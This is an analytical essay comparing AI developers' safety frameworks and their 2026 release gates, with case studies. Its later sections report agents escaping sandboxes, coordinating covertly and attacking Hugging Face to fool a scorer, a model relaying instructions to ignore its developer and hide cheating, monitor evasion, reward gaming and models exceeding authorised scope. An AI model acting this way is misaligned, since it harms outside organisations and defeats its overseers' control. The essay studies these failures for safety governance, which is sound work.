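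Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. If it publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, which don't include biological weapons. The policy therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish an analysis before using a model internally. In practice, Anthropic does seem to have a gate for internal use, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its review process before internal deployment.

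Some of Anthropic's plans are concrete enough to check. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the results of bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the target is far more definite than "a strong argument".

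### Biological weapons: Google's two tiers

Google also has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both concerning attackers with low to medium resources. At the Critical Capability Level, a model gives these attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. At the Tracked Capability Level, which Google added for these weapons in April 2026, the model creates a material risk of attacks whose harm is significant but not severe. Google gives no figures for "significant" or "severe".

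A model that reaches an alert threshold may soon reach a Critical level, and Google may respond by preparing safeguards or simply by moving the alert. A model at the Tracked level is already dangerous enough to need safeguards, an assessment of residual risk and approval before external release. At the Critical level, Google adds a safety case and recommends security level 2+, its name for RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

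Without the Tracked level, a model just short of Critical would count as acceptable under the framework without further safeguards. The new tier fills that gap for these weapons. Google's other two misuse categories, cyber and harmful manipulation, have no equivalent tier.

Google's new tier also has a gap. The rule for accepting a model at either level refers to a recommended level of security, but Google recommends one only for the Critical level. For a Tracked model, it would have to use the rule's alternative and judge that the existing security is adequate. It can also do this at the Critical level, for instance if its security matches what others apply to similar models. Level 2+ is therefore better understood as a default than as a condition of release.

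For misuse risks such as weapons, Google's deployment safeguards apply only to external release. Employees may use a Critical model without them because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. For models that can do AI research or get around human oversight, Google also requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure.

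That approval depends on knowing what the model can do, and Google commits to a full capability assessment only before the first external deployment. By then, staff may have used the model for months. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier, but it doesn't promise to.

Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. Outsiders can find out who would sign off on a dangerous model at the other three companies.

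### The frameworks against the seven tests

The table applies the seven tests from the previous section to the published wording. It does not measure how carefully each company acts in practice. "Unclear" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Met for the levels listed. Each has a plan, but cyber has no threshold. | Met. Critical has an order to halt where the safeguards would be. | Partly. The Tracked weapons level has no recommended security level. | Met. All three ratings have measures attached. |
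| Satisfiability | Met for its own plans, which build on existing protections. Unclear for the recommendations. | Unclear at High ("sufficiently minimize"). Not met at Critical until a standard exists. | Met, because Google may judge existing security "adequate". | Partly. Critical includes risks that "cannot be mitigated", but release requires mitigation. |
| Agreement | Partly. Its plans can pass a model that its recommendations would hold back. | Unclear. Two tables differ on when misalignment needs a report. | Met. Each kind of level has one acceptance rule. | Not met. Development at Critical has two different standards. |
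| Monotonicity | Met. The upper weapons threshold needs protection "at least as strong". | Met. Critical extends safeguards to development. | Met. Critical adds a safety case to the Tracked requirements. | Not met. Only Critical security is limited to what is "commercially practicable". |
| Common threat model | Partly. The upper threshold concerns well-resourced teams, but the plan starts from ASL-3. | Met for cyber. Separate safeguards address theft, misuse and misalignment. | Partly. States may want cyber-capable weights, but level 2+ targets non-state attackers. | Unclear. No domain has published scores for both capability and safeguards. |
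| Timing | Partly. Analysis of an internal model can follow its deployment. | Partly. Testing during development depends on forecasts. | Partly. Full assessment may come after high-risk internal use. | Met for cyber. A model stays provisionally High until testing ends. |
| Next step after failure | Partly. Firm promises to delay cover only some situations. | Met. The advisory group can propose other conditions or safeguards, and Critical means a halt. | Unclear. Release waits for approval, with no rule for a model that never gets it. | Met. The decision-makers can require more tests or safeguards. |

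In its table of risk levels, Meta allows development of a Critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A few paragraphs later, it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The two requirements might be the same, but Meta doesn't say so.

The monotonicity failure is odder because, as written, only the requirement for Critical, the more dangerous level, has a commercial exception. At High, Meta promises tighter access controls and security to prevent theft of the weights. At Critical, it promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta surely doesn't mean to guard its most dangerous models less carefully, and elsewhere it describes strict limits on who can access them.

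Two tables in OpenAI's framework are inconsistent about when misalignment safeguards are needed. The main table requires them only for cyber. The second table, which covers abilities OpenAI is still researching, suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. It is therefore unclear whether a model that is High only in biology needs the report. OpenAI calls the entries in the second table "potential" responses, so it may not have adopted this one yet.

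OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations. This framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for either, and OpenAI deliberately dropped persuasion from the 2025 version. The same release can therefore be subject to two different lists of serious risks, and a model that raises no concern under one may need attention under the other.

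The table isn't a ranking. Meta does badly on agreement partly because it writes down more statements that can be compared, while Google does well partly because "acceptable" is compatible with almost any decision. A developer could pass most of these tests by publishing a single, uninformative sentence that promises adequate safeguards for every dangerous model.

The failures also differ in how hard they are to fix. Meta could fix both of its failures quickly by editing the text. Writing OpenAI's missing Critical standard would require technical work on safeguards for models unlike any that existed when the company wrote the rule. Anthropic would have to reach much stronger security or explain why its plan is enough without it.

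Even if each framework were consistent, the four could still classify the same model differently. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's upper threshold is measured against a world with the best AI models of 2023, and Google's against one with no generative AI. The frameworks also cover different attackers. A model that helped only experts to design a new pathogen could reach OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's upper threshold but might fall outside Google's two levels, which concern attackers with low to medium resources.

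### Earlier comparisons of the frameworks

In the most detailed outside assessment, from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall was on criteria where no company did well.

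Nearly all the companies were weakest in the same areas. They generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, didn't specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and didn't search systematically for unknown risks. The lack of numerical risk limits helps explain why so many entries in the table depend on words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently".

These scores are a poor guide to the current documents because Anthropic, Google and Meta have published new versions since, and only OpenAI's framework is the same. The scores also don't measure consistency, because a framework can earn credit for a well-defined threshold and a well-described safeguard even if the two address different attackers.

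*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what companies' policies share but does not score them. The shared elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, thorough elicitation, rules on when to test, accountability, and conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. The 2025 editions cover 12 companies and predate the current Anthropic, Google and Meta policies.

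The conditions for halting development have changed a good deal. OpenAI still requires a halt at Critical until it has a safeguards standard for that level. Meta's first framework, from 2025, prescribed "Stop" at Critical, but its second prescribes the milder "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also widened the trigger from models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario to models that would substantially contribute to one, so more models should now meet it.

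The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic firmly commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

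## How can mismatched criteria block a release?

A working safety gate holds a dangerous model back until the safeguards are ready. In a deadlock, the model is also held back, but nothing the developer is allowed to do will ever get it through. Both look the same from outside because the launch date passes without a release. The difference is whether the developer can do anything now, within its own rules, to bring the model closer to passing.

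Suppose red-teamers break Heron's biology filter. If the developer can fix the filter and have them test it again, the gate has only delayed the release, even if the fix takes a year. Heron is deadlocked if the rules require an unbreakable filter and don't allow the developer to retrain the model, limit who uses it or shelve it.

A release can deadlock because nobody can meet a requirement, because several steps depend on each other in a circle, or because a threshold requires safeguards that nobody has specified. None of the 2026 cases described here became a true deadlock. OpenAI came closest with its model Astra, and it seems to have avoided deadlock partly by interpreting its own rule loosely.

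### A requirement beyond one company's reach

A requirement that a company can't meet alone is likely to concern security against theft. In 2024, RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
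| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those same organisations |

RAND judged that level 5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Even a company that encrypts its weights and vets its staff can't find out by itself what a foreign intelligence agency can do.

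Suppose Heron's framework requires level 5 security for any model that can break into well-defended systems. This is reasonable, because a hostile state would badly want such a model. But Heron can't meet the requirement through more effort, and restricting access doesn't help, because someone can steal the model without having an account. Heron has to wait for security technology to improve, while a competitor with no such rule can release a similar model.

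Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for its upper weapons threshold, but this can't cause such a deadlock because the company hasn't promised to meet it alone.

OpenAI's framework doesn't use RAND's levels. For High models, it lists practices such as layered defences, multi-factor authentication and independent audits, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker they must stop. This makes a deadlock unlikely, but Stein-Perlman, on ailabwatch, pointed out that nobody can work out a security level from such principles. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes encryption of saved copies of the model and stricter isolation, but doesn't give a level either.

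### Safeguards that nobody had specified

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical cyber level before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it had not published safeguards for the Critical level by the time Astra arrived.

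On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new, stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Help Net Security noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

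After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. It restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new requirements for the training environment.

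On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical in cyber, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Some of the strongest evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack real software without giving it any ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

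Results from outside tests were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges using real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems, so the company could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the classification with stricter requirements.

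OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but it blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access through a programme called Daybreak.

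### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* described OpenAI's steps as following the framework's rules for a model this capable. The steps did follow the general rule that Critical models need extra safeguards during development. They are much harder to reconcile with the order to halt, because OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

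OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only after it has classified a model as Critical, which it did on September 1, four days after restarting the large training run. But the framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If the halt depends on a formal classification, a developer can also delay it by taking longer to classify the model, and a good rule wouldn't create that incentive. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it delayed the classification deliberately.

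A better defence is that OpenAI had already specified the standard, though part of it was probably unfinished while smaller-scale development went on. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, and the controls announced on August 7 may have been the security half. But OpenAI says it held back larger runs "while we established higher bars for the safety and security of their training environment". It seems to have replaced the full halt with a partial one and written the missing standard as it went along. That may well have been a sensible way to handle Astra, but version 2 requires a full halt.

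The September 1 announcement contained something like a Critical standard. It required safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also its test for High models. Stein-Perlman had objected in 2025 that this phrase could serve as the standard for any level of danger, and OpenAI used it that way with Astra.

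OpenAI's most specific evidence on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for this test in the framework, in its August posts or on September 1. The internal report that informed the decision may contain one, but outsiders can't tell whether a score of 85%, for example, would have stopped the release.

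A new model with better safeguards than the last one can still be riskier to release if it is also more dangerous without them. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests and Sol 41%, nearly five times as many. If those shares translated directly into risk, Astra would be the safer release only if it was less than about five times as dangerous as Sol without safeguards. They don't translate directly, because OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and account bans. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that attack models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so lower scores for those models are to be expected.

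OpenAI had separate evidence on whether the model would cause harm by itself. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. The company had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks when testers told it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because other tests showed it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. The company published no minimum for how easy a model must be to monitor.

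### Steps that wait for each other

A strict halt on development can block the work needed to lift it. To write a good standard for Critical models, a developer needs to know how such models behave and which safeguards work on them, which it can best learn by running experiments. If those experiments count as development, the developer can't start them until it has written the standard. OpenAI avoided this problem by continuing with smaller runs. Version 2 doesn't define "further development", so it's unclear whether the halt was meant to cover those runs.

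OpenAI had a similar problem with its safety research in August. It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before restarting the largest run. Researchers needed to work with Astra to produce some of that evidence, but many experiments were on hold because their computing environments didn't meet the new security requirements. As of August 18, a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

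The large run had to wait for safety research, and the safety research had to wait for the engineers to secure an environment. This wasn't a deadlock, because the engineers could do that without any evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI shortened the wait by moving the safety research first. Starting with experiments that mattered more to its products would have delayed the evidence but not prevented it.

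OpenAI later described a similar order for all its frontier models in its November account. It said that during research it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), because it can't yet fully depend on alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access. Researchers can therefore test a new model's behavior in the sandbox before anyone has shown that it is well behaved.

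On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations for signs that Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found some and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. After reviewing 141,006 runs, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

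Anthropic describes cyber evaluations as "a critical step in developing and releasing models" because it uses the results to design safeguards. Its scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so the missing results wouldn't automatically have blocked a release. But if the halt had continued, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying new models and guessing how much protection they needed.

Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause. Reuters reported that tests by outside partners stopped for "several weeks". Anthropic announced on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that these tests had also resumed. It didn't give the exact date, but the announcement means the external halt lasted at most 39 days.

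Anthropic restarted the external tests with new conditions for anyone who tests an unreleased model with weakened cyber safeguards:

- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It instructs the model not to use the internet, where the July prompts had wrongly told it that it had no access.
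- Testers check that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task is more likely to look for targets elsewhere.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the evaluation begins. This could be circular, since testers have to put a dangerous model in the sandbox to find out whether the sandbox can hold it. Anthropic's solution is to have the model first look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and only then try to break out, with no internet access and under close human supervision. Ideally, testers put the sandbox inside a second one. Nobody has proved that the outer sandbox will hold either, but the model would have to escape both.

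Anthropic could meet each of these conditions with ordinary engineering and its partners' cooperation, so this was also a delay. Its posts on the incidents don't mention any release delayed by the halt. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still paused pending human review or an updated classifier.

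### Ways out

A developer with a blocked release can restrict access, offer a weaker model, wait or change the rule. How well each option works depends on what is blocking the release.

| Way out | Nobody can meet the requirement | The steps form a circle | Nobody has specified the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Can reduce misuse by customers, but doesn't stop theft | Helps if trusted users can supply the missing evidence | Makes a standard easier to write, but doesn't replace it |
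| Offer a weaker model | Works if the model falls below the threshold | Works if the weaker model can skip one of the steps | Works if a lower level already has a standard |
| Wait | Works only if better safeguards are on the way | Doesn't help | Works only if someone is writing the standard |
| Change the rule | Works, but may mean accepting more risk | Putting the steps in a new order may cost no safety | Solves the problem if the new rule contains a real standard |

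OpenAI relied heavily on restricted access to release Astra, and did the same in November for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Defenders can fix such flaws before attackers find them. But OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in the same tier of its Daybreak programme, and the safeguard depends more on good vetting as OpenAI adds customers.

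OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in that tier and, on the same day, opened the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rates High, to everyone in the tier. Most customers therefore got a useful tool without waiting for the more dangerous model.

A developer can also return to an earlier version of a model. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. It fixed the training environments and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. Going back loses fairly little training if the developer catches the problem early. It's much less attractive when customers want the dangerous skill, as with Heron's biology.

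OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. A delay is most useful when staff know what they must finish to end it. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer. OpenAI was less specific in public about what would end the hold on its largest run. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

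Changing the rule is usually the fastest way to unblock a release, but it can also do the most damage, because a developer can use it to release the kind of model the gate was supposed to stop. Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause in February 2026. OpenAI can relax its safeguards under its marginal-risk clause only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor whose model prompted the change.

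These conditions don't help when there is no Critical standard, so OpenAI did need to change the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was doing so in August, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. A new version could specify the missing safeguards and the scores they must reach. OpenAI would need to publish those scores before it tests the next Critical model, since otherwise it could set the pass mark at whatever level the model reached.

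## How can mismatched criteria leave a risk unchecked?

Unlike a deadlock, an oversight gap (a risk, a model or a stage of development that no threshold or gate covers) doesn't hold up a launch. Anyone who compared the two numbers could have spotted the gap in the earlier example, between a threshold at 60 and a review that started at 65. Other gaps are harder to see because there are no numbers to compare:

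- An untracked ability: Heron's developer tests it for biology and hacking, but its real talent is talking people out of their savings.
- An uncovered stage: the gate is at release, and Heron does its damage during a test months earlier.
- A safeguard against the wrong harm: the developer fears that Heron will speed up AI research faster than people can supervise it, and responds by making the weights harder to steal.
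- An unmeasured tendency: Heron is no better at hacking than the previous model, but much more inclined to do it when nobody has asked.

OpenAI's rules and models have provided an example of each kind of gap since 2025. OpenAI has also published long accounts of what went wrong, so its competitors don't necessarily have fewer gaps.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk. It rated a model Critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A dangerously persuasive model therefore had to pass a safety gate before release.

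OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company planned to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

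OpenAI argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need answers from society as a whole, and that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and could find only one criterion that would exclude persuasion, which is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees why the framework would leave out harms that people can fix once they start. But he objects that persuasion can stop people from wanting to fix them, and a sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its users that it isn't especially persuasive.

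TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune story, reports other reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to underestimate deception as language models become more convincing. Courtney Radsch, who studies AI ethics, worried about children, people with little digital literacy and citizens of authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher found the change reasonable because disinformation is hard to assess before release.

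The best argument for OpenAI's choice not to track persuasion is probably that persuasion is hard to measure. Testers can see fairly quickly whether an attack on a computer works, but whether a conversation will change someone's vote depends on the person and may take months to show. Still, this difficulty is a reason to set a rough threshold or do more research. OpenAI has a second list for such cases, but persuasion isn't on it either. That list, called Research Categories, covers abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as deliberately underperforming on tests.

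The measures OpenAI chose instead apply mostly to customers, and mostly after release. They may lead OpenAI to ban a political campaign from using its models, but they don't require it to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

They also do little when no customer is involved. Mowshowitz suggested in 2025 that a highly persuasive model might be able to convince other AIs, and OpenAI saw something similar in 2026. During the Hugging Face attack described below, one agent (a copy of a model working on a task alone) paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports a separate case in which an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. Neither case shows how well AI persuades people,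 and a test on human volunteers would not have detected either.

The gap is narrower than it was in 2025. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework and Google's framework both cover harmful manipulation. But persuasive ability still can't qualify an OpenAI model as High or Critical, so it triggers none of the duties that come with those levels.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release.

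None of the gates in OpenAI's framework clearly applied to the test. The research model was never going to be released, so the release gate did not apply. A Critical rating would have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The rule for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability applies only if the developer counts testing as use.

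OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do and what protection they would need. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, but testers can still leave the monitor on, because a monitor that only watches the run doesn't lower the score of a model that stays within the rules.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, then looked for help in other organisations' systems. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

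*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

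Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every job in which a model could use tools. The agents got back online on July 8, after an earlier repair had cut them off. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

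CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. The security team closed one known route and rebuilt the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

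Someone had already seen the behaviour, so more monitoring alone would not have fixed this. A gate before the tests restarted might have helped if it had required the people in charge to ask other teams about unexplained agent behaviour.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted the company's stronger claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

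The replay suggests that the missing coverage mattered greatly. But OpenAI had studied this incident closely while improving its monitors, so an unfamiliar kind of attack would be a harder test.

The outside review was useful but narrow. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

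OpenAI also set the dates the reviewers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as July 7 to 13, but the reviewers say the period officially began on June 26 and that nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. It therefore gives good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether the repairs work.

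METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including being able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

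Anthropic has had the same problem. The three break-ins it disclosed, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to, also happened during testing.

### Protection against the wrong harm

A developer can track the right ability at the right stage and still choose a safeguard that does not address the danger. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Vetting customers helps against malicious users but does not stop a model from acting on its own, which can happen during development, before there are any customers. OpenAI says it strengthened Astra's protections against both risks.

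The framework's rules for AI self-improvement are a poorer match. A model is rated High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tracks this ability partly because it could make AI systems harder for people to control. But a High rating triggers only security against theft, which doesn't protect against a model that has permission to work on OpenAI's training code and misuses it.

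Mowshowitz pointed out that under this rule OpenAI could offer such a model to the whole world through an API. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a model that can do the work of a good research engineer will probably be good at hacking too, and a High cyber rating would trigger safeguards against misalignment.

Even those safeguards might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. For each plausible way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, OpenAI has to make at least one of five arguments: that the model can't act by itself, that its values keep it from doing harm, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. None of these arguments would have been valid in July, when the agents acted for days without human direction, knowingly went beyond their tasks, escaped from their sandboxes and stayed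 undetected for more than a week.

The attack did far too little damage to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI could therefore have shown, correctly, that a misaligned model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the attack could still have happened. This kind of failure deserves its own gate because a more capable model could do far more damage in the same way.

### Able and inclined

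In tests of ability, the testers tell the model to attack, so the results show little about what it tends to do. A model that attacks only on request can get the same score as one that attacks whenever it gets stuck.

Suppose two versions of Heron both score 70 on a hacking test. In ordinary work, the old version exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks and the new one once in 200. If staff give Heron 20,000 tasks a day, they can expect two incidents daily from the old version and 100 from the new one. A capability threshold treats the two versions as equally dangerous. Hacking ability still matters because it limits how much harm a model can do when it exceeds its permissions, so a developer needs to measure both that ability and how often the violations occur.

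*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The internal stage worked as a gate, but only after staff had encountered the failures.

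GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a model because of its behaviour. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

A published capability threshold does not appear to have stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI had already released the original GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, even though it was rated Critical in cyber, the highest level in the framework. If GPT-6.1 had behaved as well as the original, its ability alone would not have been a reason to treat it differently.

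The other half of the if-then rule may have stopped GPT-6.1, since safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a misaligned model. But OpenAI has never published a limit on how often a model may go beyond its permissions, so someone had to judge, under the framework or outside it, that GPT-6.1 did so too often. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A judgement made outside the framework therefore seems the more likely explanation.

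The decision was cautious, but without a published limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much GPT-6.1 would have to improve before release, or whether the company would apply the same standard to its next model.

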